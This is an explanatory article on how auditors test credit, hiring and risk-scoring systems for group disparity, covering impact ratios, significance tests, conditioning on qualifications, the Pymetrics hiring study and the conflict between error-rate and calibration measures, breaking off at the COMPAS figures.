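# Testing algorithmic systems for group disparity: metrics, counterfactual tests and proxy variables

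## What a test for group disparity compares

Lenders, employers, public agencies and hospitals use software to score people and help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or a place in a care programme. Such a system can treat groups differently even if group membership is not among its inputs. In the simplest test for group disparity, the tester collects the system's decisions and sorts the people by a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The tester then compares how often each group got the favourable decision, how often the system was wrong about its members, and how things turned out for them afterwards. Any measured difference of this kind is a disparity, whether or not it has a good justification.

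Most of the tests come from credit and hiring. The earliest date from the 1960s and 1970s, and some of these needed only two groups' pass rates on a written exam.

### From inputs to a decision

A credit model uses inputs such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and past payments. Developers train it on the lender's records of earlier borrowers, with each borrower's repayment or default as the label. Training finds a way of weighing the inputs that separates the people who repaid from those who did not. The model then weighs a new applicant's inputs in the same way to produce a score, often an estimated probability of repayment. The lender sets a cut-off and lends only to applicants who score above it. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the French financial supervisor ACPR, describes scoring applicants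 and applying a cut-off as the usual way of granting a loan.

The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the model. In lending, a stricter cut-off rejects more applicants who would default, but also more who would have repaid. If two groups' scores are distributed differently, moving the cut-off changes the gap between their approval rates, so a test result at one cut-off may not hold at another. Some systems have no fixed cut-off. For example, a recruiter may take the top twenty names from a ranking, or a loan officer may read the score and then decide.

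### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs at least the decision on each person and that person's group. Group membership is often harder to get. In 2025, the ACPR held workshops with banks and insurers and found that most of the firms collected little beyond sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance policies. Chhun and colleagues point out that auditors cannot detect disparities between groups they cannot observe.

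To compare approval rates, an auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and the decision. To count mistakes, the auditor also needs later outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid or the new employee did well. More detailed data allows further tests. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large US online lender, used loan-level data with every input to the lender's underwriting model. The auditors could check whether loans to one group earned systematically more profit than loans to another, a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Higher profit from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much for the risk it posed.

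Brookings' policy paper *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls for unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models. With that access, an auditor of hiring software can examine the scores and rankings, the selection rates of subgroups, the outcome the developers chose to predict, and whether the inputs include group membership or a proxy for it. Two early audits differed in how much they examined. The consultancy ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment by the hiring-software firm HireVue, but did not analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly. Researchers from Northeastern University examined documentation, data and source code from another vendor, Pymetrics, and looked at seven models. Both audits found that the vendor had met a legal bar for non-discrimination, so readers can learn little from that finding alone about how thorough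 an audit was.

The auditor must also choose which decision to test, because many processes have several. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), for example, audited Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant disparity. Testing each stage separately revealed five disparities that the overall comparison had missed, including differences between the sexes in shortlisting (ratios of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs) and salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

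### A lender and two groups

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model does not use group as an input and applies the same cut-off to everyone.

In group A, 800 applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves 800 people, of whom 720 repay and 80 default. In group B, 600 applicants would repay. The lender approves 500 people, of whom 450 repay and 50 default.

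| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Rejected | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Rejected | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells have standard names. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and an approved applicant who defaults is a false positive. A rejected applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and a rejected applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative. "Positive" here means the lender predicted repayment and approved the loan. In criminal justice, where the software predicts reoffending, a positive prediction counts against the person.

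Five rates follow from the tables.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved, out of all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Base rate | Would repay, out of all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| True positive rate | Approved, out of those who would repay | 720/800 = 90% | 450/600 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Approved, out of those who would default | 80/200 = 40% | 50/400 = 12.5% |
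| Precision | Would repay, out of those approved | 720/800 = 90% | 450/500 = 90% |

True positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the number of approved applicants who repay. The true positive rate divides that number by all applicants who would repay, while precision divides it by all applicants who were approved. In group A, both happen to be 720 out of 800, or 90%. In group B, the true positive rate is 75% and precision is 90%.

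An applicant who would repay has a one in four chance of refusal in group B and a one in ten chance in group A. Among applicants who would default, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. A manager who looked only at the loans granted would not see these differences, because nine in ten borrowers repay in both groups.

The tables also include whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real lender rarely knows. The lender sees the top row of each table but only the total of the row beneath. It could calculate the selection rates and the precision from its own records, but it would need the missing cells to calculate the base rates and both error-related rates. Lenders can estimate those cells with methods called reject inference, which Chhun and colleagues say have had mixed success.

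### Disparity, bias and discrimination

Chhun and colleagues distinguish disparity, bias and discrimination in a paper that does not state an official ACPR position. A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, outputs or performance. A model that uses income will give different scores to groups with different incomes, and that alone does not make it unjust. A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard, most often one of accuracy. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable in its context, given the harm, the rights at stake and the law. People often use "bias" and "discrimination" interchangeably and treat any disparity as proof of both.

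The invented lender's 30-point gap in selection rates is a disparity, which anyone with the decisions and group labels can confirm. Whether it is also a bias depends on the standard, so a critic who calls the lender biased needs to say which standard it fails. The lender fails if people who would repay should have the same chance of approval in both groups, because it approves 90% of them in one group and 75% in the other. It meets the standard that approvals should be equally reliable, since 90% of approved applicants repay in each group. Chhun and colleagues describe a third standard, which compares the gap in a model's outputs with the gap in actual outcomes. The groups differ by 20 points in repayment and 30 points in approvals, so by this measure the lender has amplified an existing difference.

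Whether a bias amounts to discrimination depends on its justification, which no calculation can settle. The same paper cites European Commission guidance on car insurance, issued after the EU's top court ruled in 2011 against pricing by sex. Men statistically drive cars with bigger engines and are taller than women on average, so pricing by engine size or by height could leave men paying more. The guidance allows insurers to charge more for a powerful engine because engine size bears directly on risk, but it doesn't allow pricing by height, which has no objective connection with accidents.

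All three levels start from a disparity between groups, so they miss cases where a lender wrongs individuals without producing one. For example, a lender could reject some group B applicants because of their group and approve an equal number of weaker group B applicants, which would leave the selection rates unchanged.

### Why the tests grew up in US hiring and credit law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. The two American concepts can conflict. A lender could correct scores that misstate one group's risk by giving the model each applicant's race and gender, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*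 points out that this would violate fair-lending law.

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, concerned a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect in 1965, the company let Black employees work only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments open to white workers. The company then required a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor, and a diploma plus satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests for new employees in other departments. The passing scores were near the national median for high-school graduates, so they would have screened out about half of them.

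Duke Power's diploma and test requirements already worked as a scoring system with a cut-off and no input for race. To show their effect, the Court compared pass rates and schooling by race. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, according to the 1960 census. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two used by Duke Power. Neither comparison used figures for the company's own applicants, a weakness that later testers would try to avoid. The Court also noted that white employees without diplomas, hired before the requirement existed, had continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. This outcome counted against the claim that the work required a diploma.

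The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate behind the new requirements, but the Supreme Court held that good intent was no defence. The Act also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and the employer had to show that a requirement was related to the job. After that, a difference in pass rates could be enough to start a case, so employers, plaintiffs and agencies all had reason to care how it was measured. Federal agencies later adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. Chhun and colleagues note that Britain's Equality Act 2010, by contrast, has no standard threshold or metric, and judges weigh the evidence case by case.

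After legislating against discrimination in hiring, Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, at first to deal with discrimination against women who sought credit, and later extended it. The Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* shows that the law now forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. The method of proof came from employment law. Under a 1977 regulation, the "effects test" of *Griggs* was to apply to judgements of creditworthiness. The passage is reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records, and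 a fair-housing group has challenged the new rule in court.

### Three questions

There are three kinds of test for group disparity. The first compares decisions, errors or later outcomes between groups. The second checks whether the decision on a particular person would change if that person belonged to another group. The third identifies which inputs account for the difference.

The invented lender shows why answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Its selection rates for groups A and B differ by 30 percentage points, but its model does not use group as an input. Changing a rejected applicant's group from B to A, and nothing else on the form, would therefore never lead to approval. A harder version of the same question is whether the applicant would also have had a different income or address as a member of group A. Because the lender uses the same model and cut-off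 for everyone, the gap must come from the other inputs, such as income, debts or payment history, but the approval figures don't show which.

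## Comparing selection rates

Comparing selection rates requires the least data. The hypothetical lender approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B. An auditor can describe that gap as a difference of 30 percentage points, as a ratio, or by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. These measures sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

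The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the lender, it is 0.50 divided by 0.80, or 0.625.

In US hiring, the usual threshold for the ratio of selection rates is 0.8. It comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a substantially lower rate of selection. An employer with the lender's ratio of 0.625 would fall below this threshold.

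The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 might not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual pool of candidates. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

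The comparison normally starts with the whole selection process for one job. If the overall result, or "bottom line", shows no adverse impact, the agencies don't usually examine the separate stages. The Barcelona audit, however, found gaps in shortlisting that did not show up in the overall hiring figures.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII itself covers disparate impact, so private plaintiffs and state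 agencies could still bring cases after a rescission and would need a way to measure the gap in selection rates.

Lenders use a similar measure called the adverse impact ratio. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, the data scientist Andrew Green describes it as a group's approval rate divided by that of a control group, such as white applicants. Many lenders flag ratios below 80% or 90%. The choice of denominator can change the result. If a lender approved 90% of Asian applicants, 80% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants would be 82.5% when compared with white applicants and about 73% when compared with Asian applicants, the group with the highest approval rate.

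The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. Suppose a company passes 9,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 9,200 of 10,000 from another. The ratio of selection rates is 0.98, which looks close to equal. But the company rejects 1,000 people from the first group and 800 from the second, so the ratio of rejection rates is 1.25. For the hypothetical lender, the ratio of rejection rates is 2.5.

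This matters most when nearly everyone passes. A company that passes 98% of one group could reject 21% of another, more than ten times the rate, and still meet the four-fifths threshold. When almost nobody passes, a small difference can be enough to fail. Selection rates of 1.0% and 1.3% give a ratio of 0.77, which is below the threshold, although the gap is only three applicants in a thousand.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

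Small numbers can produce large gaps by luck. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the variation that luck would produce if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. The auditor pools the two groups to estimate that shared chance, p, and then calculates:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck would typically produce. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Auditors conventionally call a gap that large statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if only luck were at work.

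For the lender, the pooled approval rate is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 0.65. The standard error is 0.0213, so z is 0.30 divided by 0.0213, or about 14, which makes chance an implausible explanation for the difference.

| Lower group selected | Higher group selected | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 0.625 | 14.1 | Fails | Significant |
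| 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | Fails | Not significant |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 9,200 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 4.9 | Passes | Significant |

The ratio measures only the size of the gap, while z also grows with the number of applicants. If the employer in the second row had selected 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would rise to 2.8. A trivial gap can therefore be statistically significant at a very large employer, while a serious gap at a small one may not be.

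The z-test relies on an approximation that works poorly for very small groups. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible selections. In the second row, the employer selected 10 of 20 people, which can be done in 184,756 ways. If group made no difference, each would be equally likely. In 44,100 of them, the first group gets exactly four of the ten places. The auditor adds up the probabilities of every split that is no more likely than the observed one, which here includes every split except five and five. The resulting p-value is 0.66, so a gap at least this large would be common if group made no difference.

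### Comparing scores instead of decisions

A lender that has not yet chosen a cut-off, or that uses the score to set an interest rate, can compare the groups' scores directly. The standardized mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If one group averages 700 and another 660, and the standard deviation is 80 in both, the standardized mean difference is 40/80, or 0.5.

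Unlike this measure, the impact ratio depends on the cut-off. In this example, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the impact ratio is 0.90 at a cut-off of 580, 0.72 at 660 and 0.51 at 740.

The standardized mean difference can miss a gap that affects decisions. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 700 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 80 in one and 40 in the other. The standardized mean difference is zero, yet a lender with a cut-off of 740 would approve about 31% of the first group and 16% of the second. An auditor should therefore also compare approval rates at the cut-offs the lender might use.

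### Small groups and many comparisons

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the auditor had too little data. The auditor can calculate the minimum detectable disparity, the smallest true gap that the test would have a good chance of finding. With selection rates near 50% and an 80% chance of detection, this gap is about 20 percentage points for 100 applicants in each group, 6 points for 1,000 and 2 points for 10,000.

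Disparities are harder to detect between intersectional subgroups, such as older Black women, because each subgroup has fewer applicants. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 subgroups. If a thousand applicants were spread evenly among them, each would have about 42, and the smallest detectable gap in selection rates between two subgroups would be around 31 percentage points.

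Auditors need to compare subgroups too, because broader comparisons may hide a gap. Suppose an employer selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women in group A, but 40% of the men and 60% of the women in group B. If all four subgroups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for each sex and 50% for each group. Yet women in group A and men in group B each have an impact ratio of 0.67 (40% divided by 60%).

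In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues against comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. Ferrara found that standard metrics often flagged intersectional groups when the apparent disparity was essentially noise, and that rigid thresholds missed significant disparities in larger groups. Ferrara instead proposes a Wald test for large groups, which, like the z-test, compares the gap with its standard error. For small groups, the method uses Bayesian inference to estimate how plausible different gaps are given the few cases available. It also identifies a "no-power zone" for each group size, in which the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis that the system is fair. An auditor should report a result in that zone as inconclusive, not as a pass.

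Testing many subgroups or jobs makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system with no real disparities, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but can hide real disparities.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It aims to keep false alarms to at most 5%, on average, of the results the auditor flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04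 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three. Without a correction the auditor would flag four, and with Bonferroni only one.

### Comparing people with similar qualifications

The hypothetical lender might reply that it rejected more people from group B because more of them had short credit histories. An auditor can check by comparing applicants whose histories are similar. Suppose the applications divide like this:

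| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 765 of 900 (85%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
| Short credit history | 35 of 100 (35%) | 245 of 700 (35%) |
| All applicants | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The impact ratio is 0.625 overall but 1.00 within each row, so the difference in credit histories accounts for the whole gap. The lender treats the groups equally in the sense that, within each row, it approves their applicants at the same rate.

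But suppose group B applicants have short histories because local banks refused to lend to them for years. Comparing people with similar histories then removes the effect of that exclusion from the measurement, even though people in group B still can't get loans.

Comparing only people with the same qualification can hide discrimination when the same organisation controls both the qualification and the outcome. Duke Power, for example, had confined Black employees to its worst-paid department. An auditor who compared pay only within departments would have found no sign of this, because the discrimination had determined which department people worked in.

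Green describes a similar dispute about controlling for FICO scores, the most common US credit scores. Some people argue that a model is fair if it denies Black and white applicants with similar FICO scores at about the same rate, since lenders are not responsible for correcting wider inequalities. Critics reply that past discrimination in jobs, housing and credit has already affected FICO scores, so controlling for them can mask the discrimination the test is meant to find. Green sees this as a disagreement about values. He suggests that lenders prioritize the uncontrolled ratio for approval decisions, because access to credit matters so much, and accuracy for models that estimate property values.

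Before controlling for a variable, an auditor should check whether group membership, or earlier treatment because of it, could have changed that variable. Job grades and supervisors' ratings are risky controls for this reason. But if the auditor controls for no qualifications, the result mixes the system's behaviour with differences in who applied. Reporting the gap with and without the control shows readers how much of it the control explains and lets them debate whether the control was appropriate.

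Controlling for qualifications can also reveal a disparity. Ferrara points out that a system may look fair on average and still consistently rank members of one group below other people with identical relevant features. His method for rankings, CONDOR, removes the parts of a person's rank and group that the observed qualifications can predict, then tests whether the remainders are related. An auditor can use it without seeing how the model works, but the choice of qualifications raises the same problem as before.

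### Combining jobs

Combining results from different jobs can hide disparities. Suppose an employer has two vacancies, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Second job | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, with a z of 2.8. But the gaps run in opposite directions, so the two groups' combined selection rates are identical. A group B applicant who wanted the first job gets no benefit from the fact that the second job favors group B.

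Combining data from several jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. If group B applies more often to jobs with low selection rates, its overall rate will be lower even if the two groups have equal selection rates within every job. This is the same arithmetic as in the credit history example.

### The Pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disparity combining jobs can hide. It uses records from Pymetrics, the hiring-software vendor whose models the Northeastern University researchers had audited earlier. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could request the removal of confidential information but couldn't veto the findings.

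Applicants to Pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. The company builds a model for each role, using game results from at least 50 current employees as positive examples and from random people in its database as negative ones. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so the researchers treated applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, though they couldn't see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

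Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives 0.90. The paper reports an average impact ratio across positions of 0.839 for Black applicants. Both figures pass the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues recount that an earlier published analysis by Pymetrics' own researchers, which also combined all applications, found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

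The new study tested each position separately, because the Uniform Guidelines concern selection for a particular job. The researchers counted adverse impact only when the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and gave results with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
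|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removes most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but leaves more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the corrected figures as their main results, but add that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to law enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer.

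On the corrected figures, the affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.74% and 18.53%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have received a recommendation.

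Grouping similar jobs still hid most of the disparities. In computer and mathematical occupations, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction. The average fell below the threshold only in architecture and engineering, at 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants, and these averages cover only eight and ten positions, respectively.

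Dividing the groups by sex raised the figures again. Of the applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the corresponding figure for Black men was 35.43%. Some of this increase may come from the choice of benchmark. The highest selection rate among eight subgroups is usually higher than the highest among four groups, which lowers the other subgroups' ratios. The overall recommendation rates for Black women and Black men, 53.0% and 52.0%, were close to the 52.5% for Black applicants as a whole.

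Missing data limits all of these results. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and 62% did not report belonging to one of the four groups in the study. The researchers expect that they have undercounted adverse impact, because they missed affected applicants and had to exclude many positions. They probably did undercount the total number of people affected, but the ratio at a given position could be too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently in the games from those who don't.

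Pymetrics says it tries to remove disparities from each model, and the seven models in the earlier audit were trained with constraints against adverse impact. The new findings do not necessarily conflict with this, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the developer's test data. A model that passed before release can therefore still produce disparities in use. The study has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so it establishes disparities at particular positions but not that any employer broke the law.

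### When the same person is rejected everywhere

Because one vendor screened applicants for all 156 employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also check whether the same people were repeatedly rejected. They call it systemic rejection when a person gets no recommendation for any position they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to exactly ten, though the second figure is based on only 522 people. More than 84% of applicants applied only once.

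Some people would be rejected from every position they applied to even if the decisions were independent. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated what would happen if a different, randomly chosen applicant went to each position, with the positions' rejection rates unchanged. As a rough illustration, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four would be rejected from all four. The study's baseline uses the actual rate at each position. Observed systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications, and the difference was statistically significant.

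The decisions could become linked in two obvious ways. Employers sometimes used the same model, and the researchers found 42 that more than one company shared. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models often evaluated the same person on the same data.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected closely matched the independence baseline. The researchers suggest that excess rejection may be distinctive to screening through a single vendor.

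That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Real applicants bring the same strengths and weaknesses to every job, so even recruiters with no contact with each other would often reject the same people. The fictitious applicants were less consistent, because the researchers treated CVs as one person's if they shared features such as name, race and sex, even if other details differed. Statistically independent decisions are therefore a useful baseline, but a poor guide to what would have happened if each employer had used its own screening system. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding. It doesn't affect their measurements of adverse impact.

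The researchers also simulated whether applying more widely would help. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, with usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. The simulation limited each person's applications to positions that shared applicants with those the person had actually applied to. People needed to apply to 25 positions before the systemic rejection rate fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

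## Comparing error rates and calibration, and why the measures conflict

The hypothetical lender looks unfair to group B if an auditor compares true positive rates, but fair if the auditor compares precision. In 2016, critics and defenders of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had a similar dispute over error rates and precision. Researchers then proved that when base rates differ between groups, a system generally can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across them.

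### Four measures in three families

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay and Y = 0 means the applicant would default. D = 1 means the lender approves the loan, and S is the applicant's score. The vertical bar means "given".

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a measure called equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates:

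Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

In words, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equalized odds, a stricter measure from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, group A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, group B)

Predictive parity starts from the decision instead of the outcome. Approved applicants must repay equally often, so both groups need the same precision, also known as positive predictive value or PPV:

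Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, group A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, group B)

Calibration within groups applies this idea to each score separately. For every score s:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

Calibration requires that if 70% of group A applicants with a certain score repay, then 70% of group B applicants with that score repay too. Some definitions also require the score itself to be 70%.

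Chhun and colleagues sort group measures into three families. Independence means that decisions don't depend on group, as when selection rates are equal. Separation means that decisions don't depend on group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency means that outcomes don't depend on group among people with the same decision or score.

| Family | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
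| Independence | Selection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Separation | True positive rate | 90% | 75% |
| Separation | False positive rate | 40% | 12.5% |
| Sufficiency | Repayment rate among approved applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Sufficiency | Repayment rate among rejected applicants | 40% | 30% |

The lender satisfies predictive parity but not full sufficiency, because the rejected applicants in group A were better risks than those in group B.

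A calibrated score doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is 95% or 75%, and these predictions are accurate in both groups. If one group has 400 approved applicants at 95% and 100 at 75%, its precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 91%. If the other group has 100 at 95% and 400 at 75%, its precision is 79%.

### Why unequal base rates cause a conflict

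The conflict follows from counting the approved applicants. Let p be a group's base rate and N its number of applicants. The lender approves TPR × p × N people who repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N people who default, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

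Rearranging gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A, this is (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.9, or 0.40. For group B, it is (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.75, or 0.125. Both match the lender's records.

Now suppose the lender improved its model until group B also had a true positive rate of 90%, and kept precision at 90%. Group B's false positive rate would be 15%, still far below group A's 40%. The base rates fix the first term of the formula at 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, so if the two groups have equal precision and true positive rates, their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion.

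Predictive parity and equalized odds are compatible in one case, when nobody who gets a loan defaults. Precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so the lender could satisfy both measures by approving 90% of repayers in each group, even though it would reject the other 10%. Full sufficiency would also require repayers to make up the same share of rejected applicants in each group. Here they would make up 29% in group A and 13% in group B, and only perfect prediction would remove that difference.

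### What the two theorems prove

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that when base rates differ between groups, a yes-or-no classification that satisfies predictive parity at a given cut-off can't also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (one minus the true positive rate) at that cut-off, except in the error-free case above. The result doesn't rule out equality in one of the two error rates.

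Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: (1) scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that, for example, 70% of people who score 70% have the outcome; (2) people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups; and (3) people who don't have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

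Suppose that in both groups, repayers have an average score of a and defaulters have an average score of b. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, the share who repay, so pa + (1 − p)b = p. Rearranged, that is (1 − p)b = p(1 − a). Unless both sides are zero, only one value of p fits a given a and b, so both groups must have the same base rate. If both sides are zero, every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores zero.

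As a check, suppose the hypothetical lender gives a score of 90% to approved applicants, 40% to rejected applicants in group A and 30% to rejected applicants in group B. These scores are calibrated, but the average score for repayers is 85% in group A and 75% in group B, and for defaulters it is 60% in group A and 37.5% in group B.

Neither theorem depends on how anyone produces the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to human decision-makers.

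### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) examined more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for the news organisation ProPublica. They compared each defendant's risk category with whether the person reoffended within two years. Their main analysis counted scores above 4 as higher risk, so a false positive was someone who scored above 4 but did not reoffend in that period.

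| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

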